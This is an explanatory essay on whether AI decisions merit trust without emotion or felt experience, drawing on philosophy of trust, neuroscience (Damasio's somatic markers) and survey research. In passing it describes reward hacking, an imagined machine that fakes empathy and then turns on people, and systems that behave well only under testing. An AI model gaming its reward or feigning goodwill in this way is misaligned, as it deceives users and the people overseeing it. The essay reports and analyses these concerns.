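# Whether machine decisions can be trusted without feeling or experience

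## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in decisions that seriously affect people's lives. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, leading systems pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, and AI is already used in settings from healthcare to critical infrastructure. Whether anyone should trust the resulting decisions depends partly on their error rates, but many people also have doubts about the kind of thing that is deciding. On this view, a computer program decides by reshuffling patterns picked up from data, and it has never been afraid, lost people or regretted mistakes, as a doctor or a judge has.

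As an argument, the doubt runs like this:

1. Good judgement in serious matters depends on the decision-maker's own emotions and lived experience.
2. AI systems have no emotions and have lived through nothing.
3. AI systems only recombine patterns that they have learned from data, so nothing else in them can do the work that emotion and experience do in people.
4. Therefore the decisions of AI systems in serious matters do not warrant trust.

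Step 1 is a claim about people, and psychologists and neuroscientists can test much of it. Step 2 depends heavily on what counts as an emotion. The argument needs Step 3 because without it, someone could accept that people need emotion to judge well and still hold that machines reach good judgements by another route.

William Stewart gives an unusually full version of the argument in *The human biological advantage over AI* (2024). He argues that the central nervous system lets humans feel the consequences of what they do, and that workable ethics grows out of this feeling. People know that murder is wrong, he writes, because they can feel something of what the victim went through. He says an AI system has "no skin in the game", so any ethics it developed would be unreliable over time. He also quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who similarly says that nobody can understand what it means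 to inflict pain without having known pain.

### Two readings of the conclusion

Step 4 can mean two things, and people who use the argument often shift from one to the other. The first is a prediction that AI systems will make worse decisions than people who feel, which outcomes can refute. If a program and a panel of experienced doctors judged the same thousand cases and the program made half as many serious mistakes, the prediction would be false for cases of that kind. The second is that a program's decisions don't merit trust even when they are good. Someone who accepts the result of the comparison may still object to handing over the decision because they think it should come from somebody who can grasp what the patient stands to lose. The number of errors is irrelevant to that objection.

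Reliance means acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform as needed, as a climber relies on a rope. Trust is reliance plus something more, such as an expectation of goodwill or commitment, though philosophers disagree about what the addition is. A critic can therefore agree that a program is fit to rely on but deny that it is fit to trust. Step 4 concerns warranted trust, which is trust that the evidence about the trusted party justifies, whether or not people feel it.

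Stewart's essay contains both readings. He accepts that AI may eventually outperform people on almost every measure but still holds that only beings who feel the results of their actions deserve trust as leaders. His reasons, though, are mostly predictions about conduct. He argues that a machine that acts lovingly because it has calculated that love works could reverse course in a single processing cycle. Like a psychopath who has learned to imitate empathy, it could turn on the people it had won over.

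The comparison with psychopaths seems weaker than it first looks. The psychopath in Stewart's account fakes empathy to pursue a selfish goal, and the harm comes as much from that goal as from the missing empathy. A machine without empathy need not have such a goal. Stewart replies that nobody could guarantee the safeguards of a system able to rewrite its own programming. This is a serious worry, but it would apply equally to a machine with feelings, which it could also rewrite. Stewart also concedes that people anger too easily and become rash, so even on his account affect sometimes makes judgement worse.

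### Affect, emotion and felt experience

Affect is the good-or-bad, calm-or-aroused side of a mental state, and it includes emotions, moods and bodily alarm. Psychologists often describe it with two scales, as *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* does. Valence runs from pleasant to unpleasant, and arousal runs from activated to deactivated. Terror and boredom are both unpleasant, but terror is high in arousal and boredom is low. An emotion is usually fairly brief, with an identifiable trigger, while a mood lasts longer and may have no single cause.

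Felt experience is what it is like to be in a state, as distinct from what the state does to behaviour. Suppose a walker comes round a bend and finds a sheer drop one step ahead. Her attention fixes on the edge, her heart speeds up, her breathing deepens, her pupils widen and blood moves from her internal organs to her muscles. She steps back, and the next time she takes that path she slows down before the bend. These are all effects of fear, and an observer with the right instruments could record them. Her felt experience is the dread as she feels it, which the instruments would miss.

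Researchers' definitions of emotion tend to emphasise what instruments can record. *The Influences of Emotion on Learning and Memory* includes a broad consensus definition, drawn from a review of 92 earlier ones, in which emotions can cause feelings of pleasure and arousal, prompt thoughts and appraisals, set off bodily changes and motivate behaviour. Only the first of these effects is about feeling. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* compares affect to an alarm system, in which negative affect signals a possible threat and a need to act, and an alarm can do this whether or not it feels anything.

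People who study animals have long had to separate what an emotion does from how it feels, because they can observe what a rat's fear does but cannot ask the rat how it feels. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* uses "affective states" for states that an animal may or may not experience, and "feelings" for the conscious experience of them. *Conscious experience and emotion* ties the two much more closely together, presenting affect as a feature of all conscious experience. The choice of definition matters for step 2. If affect must by definition be felt, then saying that machines lack it means saying that they are not conscious, and there is no agreed test for consciousness. If affect can occur unfelt, step 2 is largely a question about what goes on inside particular machines.

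*Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to give machines emotion-like states, describes a simple existing case in which iCub robots with battery sensors grow cautious as their power runs down and move less to save energy. This behaviour arises because an empty battery would stop the robot from finishing its task, and no programmer labelled it as anxiety. An internal state of this sort is usually called a functional emotion, meaning that it shapes behaviour as an emotion would, with no claim that anyone feels it. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, uses the term in the same way for states inside a language model.

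If good judgement requires only the effects of fear, a machine with suitable internal states could in principle meet that requirement. But if the feeling itself is necessary, defenders of the argument need to explain what it adds once all its effects are in place. Stewart's description of fear does not explain this, since almost everything in it (the racing heart, the diverted blood) is an effect. He would probably answer that in a living body the feeling and its effects cannot be separated.

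### Damasio on living bodies

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has studied how feeling, the body and the mind are connected for more than three decades. In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?*, an interview from September 2026, he says that consciousness originates in "homeostatic feelings". Homeostasis is the process by which a living thing keeps itself within the limits that life requires, and hunger, thirst and the panic of suffocation are the feelings that go with it. Signals from the heart, lungs and gut travel to the brainstem, partly along the vagus nerve, and Damasio's theory is that consciousness arises from the resulting picture of the body's interior. His main evidence comes from patients he and his colleagues studied. All those who had lost consciousness completely had damage to the brainstem, while large injuries to the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, impaired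 consciousness but did not abolish it completely.

Damasio therefore holds that AI devices, even very complex ones, "are not living". A robot is vulnerable in the sense that someone can unplug it or take an axe to it, but it does not get hungry, and it does not grow, decline or die. Asked whether a sufficiently vulnerable body could make an AI conscious, he said it could, "but not like our consciousness".

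The clinical evidence shows that people need a working brainstem to be conscious. It leaves open whether something built quite differently could be conscious by other means, as theorists who equate consciousness with sophisticated information processing believe. Damasio's claim is about consciousness, not directly about trust. He says that a conscious person can be very mean or very good, but that nobody could behave well without awareness of self and others. So he thinks feeling is necessary for good conduct but far from sufficient. Someone who accepts all this has strong support for step 2 and some for step 1, but has not yet shown that a machine's decisions would be bad.

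Damasio is also a co-author of *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), which treats the gap as something engineers might close. Kadambi and colleagues observe that models which handle text and images process the word "hunger" without ever experiencing need, and that their understanding is statistical, "lacking experiential grounding". They propose giving models internal variables that they would have to keep within bounds, as a body regulates its temperature or blood sugar. In support, they cite experiments in which simple learning agents helped one another only when their internal needs were linked.

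Kadambi and colleagues have weaker evidence that this lack impairs current models. Their main example is a still image of dots that people easily recognise as a human figure. When the image was rotated slightly, a model described it as a constellation, which is a failure of perception. Newer models do better on such images but still do poorly when the dots move, and Kadambi and colleagues expect further training to help. They disagree sharply with Stewart about whether the gap can ever close. Stewart holds that nobody can manufacture a central nervous system and that it has to grow.

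### How a language model is trained

The current dispute is mostly about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strength can be adjusted. Developers train it in two main stages.

In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict text. It receives a passage with the continuation hidden and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. After "She looked over the edge and stepped", a good model gives "back" a high probability. The training program compares the prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's connection strengths to make the right continuation more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. As Anthropic points out, predicting human writing well requires some grasp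 of emotion, because an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. A model can therefore learn a great deal about how frightened people behave without having faced danger itself.

The second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into a useful assistant. It combines further practice on chosen examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer and the answer receives a numerical score, called a reward. The training program then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and computer code, the score can come from an automatic check. Advice and conversation usually have no such check, so developers rely on human opinion. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these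 choices to predict scores that agree with them. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores, so people don't have to judge every answer. Step 3 of the argument fits pre-training better than this second stage, where the model changes according to the results of its own attempts.

A value function is a learned estimate of the total reward still to come from the present situation, which makes it different from the reward signal itself. In chess, the only reward may come at the end, say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If a learner blunders away the queen on move 12, the reward signal doesn't change, but the estimate might fall at once from 0.5 to 0.1. The learner can then correct the mistake without waiting for checkmate.

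The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever thinks emotions may do something similar for people. In a November 2025 podcast interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that the machine counterpart of emotion "should be some kind of a value function thing". The comparison fits the cliff path example fairly well, since dread comes before any injury. Sutskever had in mind a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. Researchers have explained cases of this kind by somatic markers, which are learned bodily reactions that tag options as good or bad. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the damage may have disrupted the man's thinking as well as his emotions. Sutskever also told Patel that anything a learning system can do with a value function it can do without one, only more slowly.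 If emotion is like a value function, a machine without emotion might need more training but still end up deciding well. However, he left open the possibility that emotions shape human values in some way that evolution built in and that people need to function.

### The main counterargument

The main reply to the argument grants that emotions carry information about what is good and bad for people, but denies that a decision-maker must have the emotions itself. A deaf technician can tune a piano with a frequency meter. Similarly, a machine could learn from measurements of people's emotional reactions, such as their pulse, facial expressions, brain activity or stated approval, until it could predict how a choice would affect them and choose accordingly. Training on human preferences is already a crude version of this, because approval is partly an emotional reaction. Li and colleagues criticize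 this training because the model learns which comforting phrases earn high ratings but never experiences whether the comfort helped. If better measurements could overcome this weakness, the reason to expect worse decisions from machines would largely disappear. Critics could still claim that a machine that decides well isn't entitled to trust, because it has nobody to grieve for even if it predicts grief accurately.

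Li and colleagues want machines to have emotion-like states of their own, but do not commit themselves to the idea that the machines would feel them. Sherry Turkle, one of the critics they discuss, warns that emotional robots offer "companionship without friendship". She is concerned about what people lose when they accept a simulation, and no improvement in the robot's performance would remove that concern. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith take a more practical line in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They write that trust in the judgement of any individual or system usually matches how much insight people have into its intentions and abilities, whether through direct checks, a track record or both, and they do not list feeling as a requirement. They are writing for a company that sells such a system, but they do not claim that it has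 already earned full trust, and they say that people and AI still need to develop the tools for finding out how far AI judgement can be trusted.

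## What it takes for trust in a decision-maker to be warranted

Anthropic suggests that trust in a system should follow insight into its intentions and abilities. This is one answer to an older question about what someone or something has to be like before trusting it makes sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* asks whether people who trust expect the other party only to take care of what they hand over, or also to have certain emotions or motives, such as goodwill. A machine without feeling could meet the first expectation but perhaps not the second.

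Trust can be justified by the evidence and still be misplaced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore distinguishes justified trust from well-grounded trust, in which the trusted party is in fact trustworthy. For example, a patient might check a surgeon's excellent record but have no way of knowing that the surgeon has started drinking before operations. The patient's trust is justified but not well-grounded. Trust can also be implausible because the conditions for it don't exist.

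The philosopher Alberto Giubilini, writing about ChatGPT on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, raises the possibility that trust and distrust are both the wrong attitudes to take towards an AI tool, however reliable it is.

### What trust adds to reliance

Much of the modern discussion starts from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which defines trust as reliance on another's good will. Customers who learn that somebody has poisoned food on the shelves of their local shop may go on buying there because they count on the new security guards or the shopkeeper's concern for profits, but they no longer trust the shop. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock, but this was reliance without trust. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because his routine had nothing to do with them.

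In 1986 Baier required the trusted party to be motivated by good will, but this could be "minimal", and she held that it can be reasonable to trust when there are no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. In *Trust*, a pair of lectures, Baier (1991) added a feeling to this motive, saying that a trustworthy person will feel some concern for those who trust her, especially if things go wrong.

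Baier's main example in the lectures comes from a John Updike story. A father persuades his three-year-old son, Harold, to jump into a swimming pool, fails to catch him, and then pulls him out. Harold's mother slaps the father. Harold grows up trusting his father and distrusting his mother, and Baier thinks this makes sense. The mother would defend her child as dependably as a "well-programmed robot", but trustworthiness is more than mechanical dependability. To trust people is to give them discretion to decide how best to look after something, and to wait to see how they did.

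The example supports the need for discretion better than the need for feeling. Harold's mother has plenty of feeling, including concern for her son, but he still does not find her trustworthy. She lacks flexibility and a readiness to forgive. A robot of the kind Baier had in mind in 1991 would lack these too, since it would do fixed things on cue. A language model is less rigid because it can respond to situations its developers never listed, though it may use this discretion badly.

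Karen Jones argued in 1996 that the feeling involved in trust is mainly in the person who trusts. On her account, trust is an attitude of optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that the other person will be "directly and favorably moved" by the thought that someone is counting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that this optimism "restricts the inferences" people will make about what the other person is likely to do. Someone who trusts a friend blames traffic when the friend is late, where a suspicious person would see contempt. This also makes people who trust easier to fool.

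Jones requires the trusted party to be "moved" by the other's dependence, which could mean feeling something or only treating that dependence as a reason to act. A doctor who checks a scan twice because a frightened patient is depending on her has been moved in the second sense, even if she is too tired to feel anything. A machine might also be moved in this sense without feeling anything.

Richard Holton's 1994 account concerns what the person trusting is ready to feel. Giubilini retells his best-known example, in which a climber can get to the top of a rock by using a rope or taking a companion's hand. Even if the two are equally reliable, the climber has an extra reason to take the hand. The climber would also feel betrayed if the companion made no effort to pull, but nobody feels betrayed by a rope. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025)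 discusses a problem that Holton raised for Baier. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will but doesn't trust the victim, so trust can't just be reliance on good will.

On Holton's account, a trusted party need not feel anything in particular, but it must be a suitable target for resentment, which means being responsible for what it does. Giubilini thinks responsibility requires autonomy and a certain level of consciousness, although he presents this as what most people would assume and does not argue for it. If he is right, felt experience is a condition for being blamed, and so for being trusted in Holton's sense.

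Katherine Hawley's 2014 account requires less. As Viehoff (2023) summarises it in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, reliance becomes trust when we believe that the other party has a commitment and will meet it. A babysitter who has agreed to arrive at seven has a commitment to the parents, even if she finds the children dull and only wants the money. Kant had no such commitment to his neighbours. On this definition, the trusted party must be able to take on commitments and must keep them, but its feelings don't matter.

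Companies make commitments but have no feelings of their own. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a company itself or only the people inside it. If a company itself can be trusted, then something can merit trust without feeling anything. A defender of the argument against AI could reply that a company keeps its promises only because people who can feel shame or loyalty work there. That may be true, but then feeling matters because it causes promises to be kept, and whether anything else could have the same effect is an open question.

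A fifth group of accounts requires the trusted party to be responsive to trust, meaning that being counted on must affect what it does. In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al (2023) uses this idea to argue against trusting AI. Al builds on work by Jones and by Thomas Simpson, who traces trust to the need to cooperate on tasks such as raising children and finding food. Al argues that trust exists to help people overcome their vulnerabilities, and that it can do so only if the trusted party responds to it. Al accepts that animals and institutions could be responsive, but holds that narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task, cannot. Al argues that people should direct their trust to those who can respond to it and answer for what they do.

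Institutions can pass Al's test, so it can't be a test of felt experience. The argument depends on the factual claim that machines don't respond to people's dependence on them, which is convincing for the systems Al discusses. A credit-scoring program gives an applicant the same score however much she is counting on the loan. Language models are a harder case. If a user writes that she will give her child a dose of medicine tonight based on the answer, that sentence becomes part of the model's input, and the model may check its arithmetic or tell her to call a pharmacist. Al could object that the model is reacting to words about dependence and not to the dependence itself. Deciding between these descriptions would require knowing what happens inside the model.

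### Ryan's case against trusting AI

The fullest argument that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it comes from Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*. Ryan was responding to an expert group set up by the European Commission, whose 2019 guidelines called for "trustworthy AI" and applied the term to the technology itself as well as to the people and organisations behind it. He lists five components of trust:

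- The truster has confidence that the other party will do something.
- The truster believes that the other party is competent to do it.
- The truster is vulnerable to what the other party does.
- The other party could betray the truster, and not merely disappoint.
- The truster believes that the other party has the right motive, either goodwill or a commitment to the relationship.

AI can satisfy the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability. Rational theorists, as Ryan calls them, think trust requires nothing more, because they treat it as a prediction about what someone will do. Ryan replies that this is only reliance. He borrows an example from Nancy Potter about a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him, but it would be odd to say they trust him.

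Ryan then argues that AI cannot meet the motive requirement for trust, whether the motive is goodwill or commitment. Goodwill requires being able to care. Programmers may give an AI system motivational states, but Ryan thinks it cannot consciously feel satisfaction or suffering, so its decisions do not matter to it. Commitment requires being an appropriate target of blame. Ryan thinks it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car's software made the decision, and he worries that calling AI trustworthy would encourage companies to try. He says that people who use eBay rely on its algorithms but trust the company.

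This argument relies heavily on the employer example, in which the women might withhold trust for two reasons. One is that his good behaviour depends on the law, so it would probably stop if the law changed or he found a way round it. His clean record cannot settle whether this prediction is right, because he built all of it under threat of punishment. Knowing his motive helps the women to predict what he would do in conditions they have not yet seen. The same is true of an AI system that behaves well during testing, so people have a practical reason to care about a machine's aims whether or not it has feelings.

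The other reason is that he despises them. Even if the women knew that he would treat them correctly for the rest of his career, they could still say that he does not deserve their trust. Ryan needs this reason because it is the only one that still holds when his behaviour can be predicted perfectly. It seems a strong reason not to trust the employer, who has ill will, but it is a weaker reason not to trust a machine that has no will towards anyone. Baier, however, would count indifference as a failing too.

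Parts of Ryan's description are out of date. He says that a machine's emotional reactions are "pre-defined and programmed", which fits a system built from handwritten rules better than a language model that has learned its responses in training. He also restricted the argument to narrow AI because in 2020 he considered general AI speculative. These limits do not show that newer systems feel anything, and his point about responsibility does not depend on how the systems work. Companies should be responsible for harm their products cause even if the products turn out to have some form of feeling.

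### Changing the concept

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (2023), Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations, but reply that trust in AI and trust between people are distinct concepts with a shared core. In both, the trusted party must be reliable, though reliability alone is not enough, and the person trusting is vulnerable in a risky situation.

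The extra element is different for people and AI systems. When a colleague holds a rickety ladder, their moral obligation not to let go on purpose gives the climber some assurance. With an AI system, Zanotti and colleagues look for assurance in fairness, transparency, respect for people's autonomy and human oversight. Their example is programs that detect skin cancer. In testing, these do about as well as doctors and in many cases better, but some have turned out to be significantly worse on dark skin. A patient with dark skin would be wrong to trust such a program because of its average score.

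This is useful advice about what to check, though the skin cancer case could equally count as a failure of reliability for one group of patients. The assurance also has a different source, because the colleague holding the ladder bears the obligation herself, while a diagnostic program's fairness depends on its designers and regulators. Ryan could say that Zanotti and colleagues have described good reasons to trust those people.

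Viehoff approaches the dispute as a problem of conceptual engineering, which means asking what a concept is for and then choosing the version that does the job best. He wants a concept of trust that keeps trust apart from reliance, explains behaviour, fits the emotions that go with trust and makes sense of distrust. Several recent accounts try to do this without requiring the trusted party to be a person:

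- Philip Nickel thinks people trust a medical AI when they give it discretion over something valuable and expect it to serve its proper purpose. If it fails, they blame the designer.
- C. Thi Nguyen thinks that to trust something is to rely on it without stopping to question whether it will come through. A climber can trust a rope in this sense, and a walker can trust the ground.
- Ferrario treats trust as a property of reliance that depends on how much checking goes with it. A radiologist who rereads one in fifty of a program's scans trusts it more than a colleague who rereads half of them.

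These accounts have different implications for familiar cases. If trust is unquestioning reliance, Kant's neighbours trusted him once they stopped checking their clocks against anything else, but Baier used the same case as an example of reliance without trust. Viehoff concludes that it doesn't much matter which concept a community adopts, as long as everyone shares it and knows what they are doing. In practice people use the word in different ways, and he thinks that in this situation the arguments against extending trust to machines are not decisive. He adds that the narrow concept has an overlooked drawback, because if nobody can trust a machine, nobody can properly distrust one either. A patient who suspects that a triage program favours the insurer over the sick has a complaint that "unreliable" doesn't capture, since the program may be doing exactly what its owner wants.

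On wider concepts of trust, such as Nguyen's and Ferrario's, a machine can merit trust without feeling anything. But broadening the definition can't settle whether people lose something important when the decider has no goodwill towards them. Someone can accept either concept and still think that a defendant deserves more than a reliable process.

### Whether people deserve a decider who grasps the stakes

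In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Christine Susienka argues that handing grave decisions to AI can degrade human dignity even if the AI reaches the same conclusions as human experts. This claim is largely separate from the debate about trust. Her examples are a defendant who receives a life sentence and a patient who is refused cover for life-saving treatment. Judges and doctors have duties to the particular people in front of them, and she thinks they fail in those duties if they merely report a machine's conclusion.

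The central idea is recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are due simply as human moral agents. It differs from admiration, which people have to earn. Susienka writes that "making a life-changing determination about another person ought not leave us cold", and holds that recognition respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight" of the decision. That person has to endorse the judgement for this particular individual, understand what it will do to their life, and face the consequences.

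Susienka argues that AI cannot do this because it lacks self-consciousness, emotion, a humanlike body and the shared vulnerability that gives rise to compassion. A judge can fall ill, lose a child or go to prison, and so has some idea of what a sentence takes away. She cites Robert Sparrow's view that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life history of the person making it. This comes closer to requiring felt experience than any of the accounts of trust, because behaving in the right way would not be enough.

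She also objects that machines judge people by statistics about others who resemble them. She says that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". This seems too strong. If nine in ten patients with a certain scan have a tumour, then a patient with that scan has good reason to agree to a biopsy. Doctors also reason this way, from trials and past patients. Her better point is that a defendant can reasonably want somebody to consider what is unusual about his case.

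The hardest case is one in which the machine is more accurate than the experts. Suppose that doctors examine a thousand patients and miss 40 treatable cancers, while a program examining the same patients misses 20. If the doctors decide alone, every patient gets a decision from someone who understands what cancer means, but 20 more people go untreated. Those 20 would probably not regard this as respect. A doctor who takes a patient's vulnerability seriously has a strong reason to use the more accurate method, and refusing it to preserve her own role would look more like self-regard than respect.

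One solution is for the program to read the scans while the doctor takes responsibility for the result, explains it to the patient and answers questions. Susienka seems to allow for this, because she asks for a human agent who takes on the further responsibility of endorsing the judgement. But she doubts that this works well in practice. Supervisors are reluctant to overrule machines, and she quotes Karen Yeung's warning that they can become "moral crumple zones", people whose main function is to absorb the blame. The worry is fair, although in the cancer example a doctor who seldom overrules the program is usually doing the right thing. The doctor can honestly endorse the program's results if she knows its record and weaknesses, even though she could not have read the scan as well herself.

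Sentencing is different, because "more accurate" has no clear meaning there. Later events can show whether a patient had cancer or whether a released prisoner reoffended (which the American risk-scoring program COMPAS tries to predict), but they can't show that the correct sentence was six years rather than four. If the machine has no demonstrated advantage, a defendant gives up nothing measurable by insisting on a human judge, and Susienka's argument is at its strongest. She also argues that people who have to apply a punishment in person keep having to ask whether it is just, and that a society that delegated the task might stop asking.

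Susienka concludes that there should be a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public debate should settle which ones. She would also count it as a failure when an official spends 40 seconds on a claimant's file and sends a form letter, because the claimant gets a human decision but very little recognition. She fears that turning to machines means giving up on doing better. When a hospital or court is choosing between systems, though, the fair comparison is with the attention that people there actually receive.

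### Reacting to what matters to the user

*Trustworthiness and co-cognition in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) tries to define what trustworthiness requires beyond good test results, without requiring the machine to care. The paper observes that a system can meet its formal objective and still stop tracking what matters to its users when conditions change. It therefore makes trustworthiness depend on "co-cognition", meaning that the system reacts specifically to the same objects that structure the user's experience.

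An object, in the technical sense, is any region of experience that an agent picks out as a separate thing. A tumour can be an object for a doctor, and perhaps a patient's distress can too. A reaction is specific when a change in that object is its minimal cause, meaning that the change is enough to produce the reaction and nothing extra is involved. The observer judges this by their own picture of what causes what.

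Suppose a hospital program has learned to warn that a patient is getting worse based on the length of the nurses' notes. It may score well for months, because nurses write more about patients who worry them. Then the hospital introduces a shorter form and the warnings stop, although patients are deteriorating as often as before. The program was tracking the length of the notes rather than the patients' condition, which is what the doctors cared about. A program with co-cognition would respond to changes in the patient's condition and not to changes in the form. The proposal therefore lists stability, generalisation and robustness as the signs to look for.

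It traces several well-known failures of AI to a lack of co-cognition, including hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, and reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. It suggests that these failures happen because current systems learn correlations. The claim that current systems systematically fail seems too sweeping, since a system could react to the right object in one task and to a stand-in for it in another.

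The definition does not require the machine to feel. The machine only has to respond to the right things in the user's experience. The proposal also offers an explanation of why trust and belief in machine consciousness tend to go together. When a system reacts to exactly what a person is attending to, the person comes to believe it shares their point of view. If this is correct, the impression that a machine understands might be a reasonable sign that it is tracking the right things, but poor evidence that it is conscious.

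Users can be wrong about what matters. A program might detect a disease from a feature of the retina that no doctor has noticed. Because it would be reacting to something outside the doctors' experience, it might fail the test even when its diagnosis is right. The proposal could perhaps count the disease itself as the shared object. But the definition relies on the observer's causal model, and a doctor who doesn't know about the retinal feature would have trouble telling whether the program had found a real sign of disease or was right by chance.

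### What people do

Whether people trust a machine is a separate question from whether they should. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness and note that a system can have either without the other. If a survey found that most people distrust AI judges, that would not show that AI judges are bad, just as a chatbot's popularity does not show that its advice is good.

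For years, studies have usually found that people are more comfortable with machines in technical work. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises earlier research in which people trusted AI more with data analysis than with tasks needing social and emotional intelligence. In that research, people's trust in robots started low and rose as they worked with them, while their trust in virtual assistants and software started high and fell, possibly because they had expected too much. Everett and colleagues also report experiments in which people were more averse to machines making moral decisions than other kinds of decisions.

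More recent results suggest that people judge different AI systems by different standards. In a global survey of 48,340 people, almost half said they were willing to trust AI in general, and they trusted it more in healthcare than in human resources. Another study, which compared 20 AI systems, found that how well a system performed was the stronger indicator of trust for Google Maps, while how moral it seemed was the stronger indicator for autonomous killer drones. Everett and colleagues also report that people strongly disapprove of autonomous weapons, even though these could be more efficient than soldiers, largely because people see the weapons as less moral. These findings suggest that a lower error rate would not by itself win the public over in the gravest cases.

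*Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should reason as its users do. It reports a survey that asked 150 people in the United States to choose between three imaginary systems. One could not explain how it reached its decisions. Another explained itself accurately but reasoned in a way that felt foreign, and the third explained itself and reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. Participants were told to assume all three were equally accurate. A statistically significant majority preferred the human-like reasoner in 5 of 16 areas, including moral advice, bail, the allocation of medical resources and military targeting. Participants were least likely to have a preference when the task was forecasting the weather or scheduling meetings.

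These are roughly the areas where Susienka thinks people deserve a human decision, but the participants were choosing among machines. Their answers show that they wanted familiar and understandable reasoning, which is different from wanting a decider that feels. A few mentioned feeling when describing where they would want human-like reasoning, and one wrote of situations needing "empathy, compassion, and romance". When Keswani and colleagues asked in more detail about self-driving cars and kidney transplants, most participants called accuracy essential, while just over a quarter called it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information. The researchers did not ask how much accuracy people would give up for human-like reasoning, which is the central question in the cancer example.

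Knowing that a partner is a machine can change how people act even when its behaviour stays the same. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Participants played repeatedly against a human or a bot, and the researchers sometimes lied about which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants learned they were playing against a bot. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return.

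Self-interest also affects trust. According to Everett and colleagues, people are less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they benefit from it, and they trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves. People's stated trust can also be a poor guide to their behaviour. In one cross-cultural study, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet they changed their moral judgements by similar amounts whichever kind advised them.

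## What feeling contributes to human decisions

People who are wary of machines in moral matters often believe that human judgement depends on feeling, and this belief is the first step in the argument against trusting AI. The best-known evidence for this belief comes from patients who kept their intelligence after a brain injury but lost much of their emotion, and then began to run their lives badly.

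The most famous of these patients is a man Antonio Damasio calls Elliot. According to an account on the website Silicon Canals, Elliot was an accountant until surgeons removed a tumour from his frontal lobe. Afterwards he scored in the superior range on every cognitive test Damasio's team gave him, and he could explain in detail what a reasonable person should do in a given situation. But he lost his job because he spent whole afternoons deciding how to file a single document, and he entered business partnerships that almost anyone else would have turned down.

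Damasio (1996), in *The Somatic Marker Hypothesis and the Possible Functions of the Prefrontal Cortex*, describes the same pattern in other patients, who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower central part of the front of the brain. They had trouble planning a working day and choosing suitable friends and partners, and they lost money and social standing through their choices. Their IQ, language, attention and memory for facts were normal, and they still knew the rules of social life. Apart from their decisions, the main change was that they showed and felt little emotion in situations that would once have moved them. Damasio reasoned that the loss of emotion helped to cause the bad decisions, because he could find no other deficit to explain them. This inference depends on how thorough the tests were, since he would have reached the same conclusion if they had missed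 another deficit.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). Suppose a woman lends her savings to a charming business partner. On Damasio's account, her experience would affect later decisions in four steps:

1. **Outcome.** The partner disappears with the money.
2. **Bodily reaction.** Her heart races and her stomach tightens when she finds out.
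3. **Stored association.** Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex records a link between this kind of situation and this kind of bodily state. It stores only the link, which can bring the state back later.
4. **Reactivation.** Years afterwards, another charming stranger offers her a deal. As she recalls the relevant facts, the link revives something like the old bodily state, and this marks the deal as bad before she has finished thinking it over.

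She still has to reason, but the marker quickly rules out some options and makes others more attractive, so she has fewer to compare. Damasio argues that without markers, all the options look about equally good, and a person has to work through every possible result by logic. This is slow and may leave out what the person has learned from experience. The lack of markers would explain the afternoons Elliot spent deciding how to file documents.

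Reactivation can happen in two ways. In the "body loop", the heart and gut change and the brain registers the change. In the "as if body loop", the brain produces the activity that such a change would have caused, without the body changing. Damasio thinks the body loop evolved first but that people may now use the "as if" loop more often. If so, a marker can help a person decide without any bodily reaction at the time, although an earlier bodily reaction created the marker.

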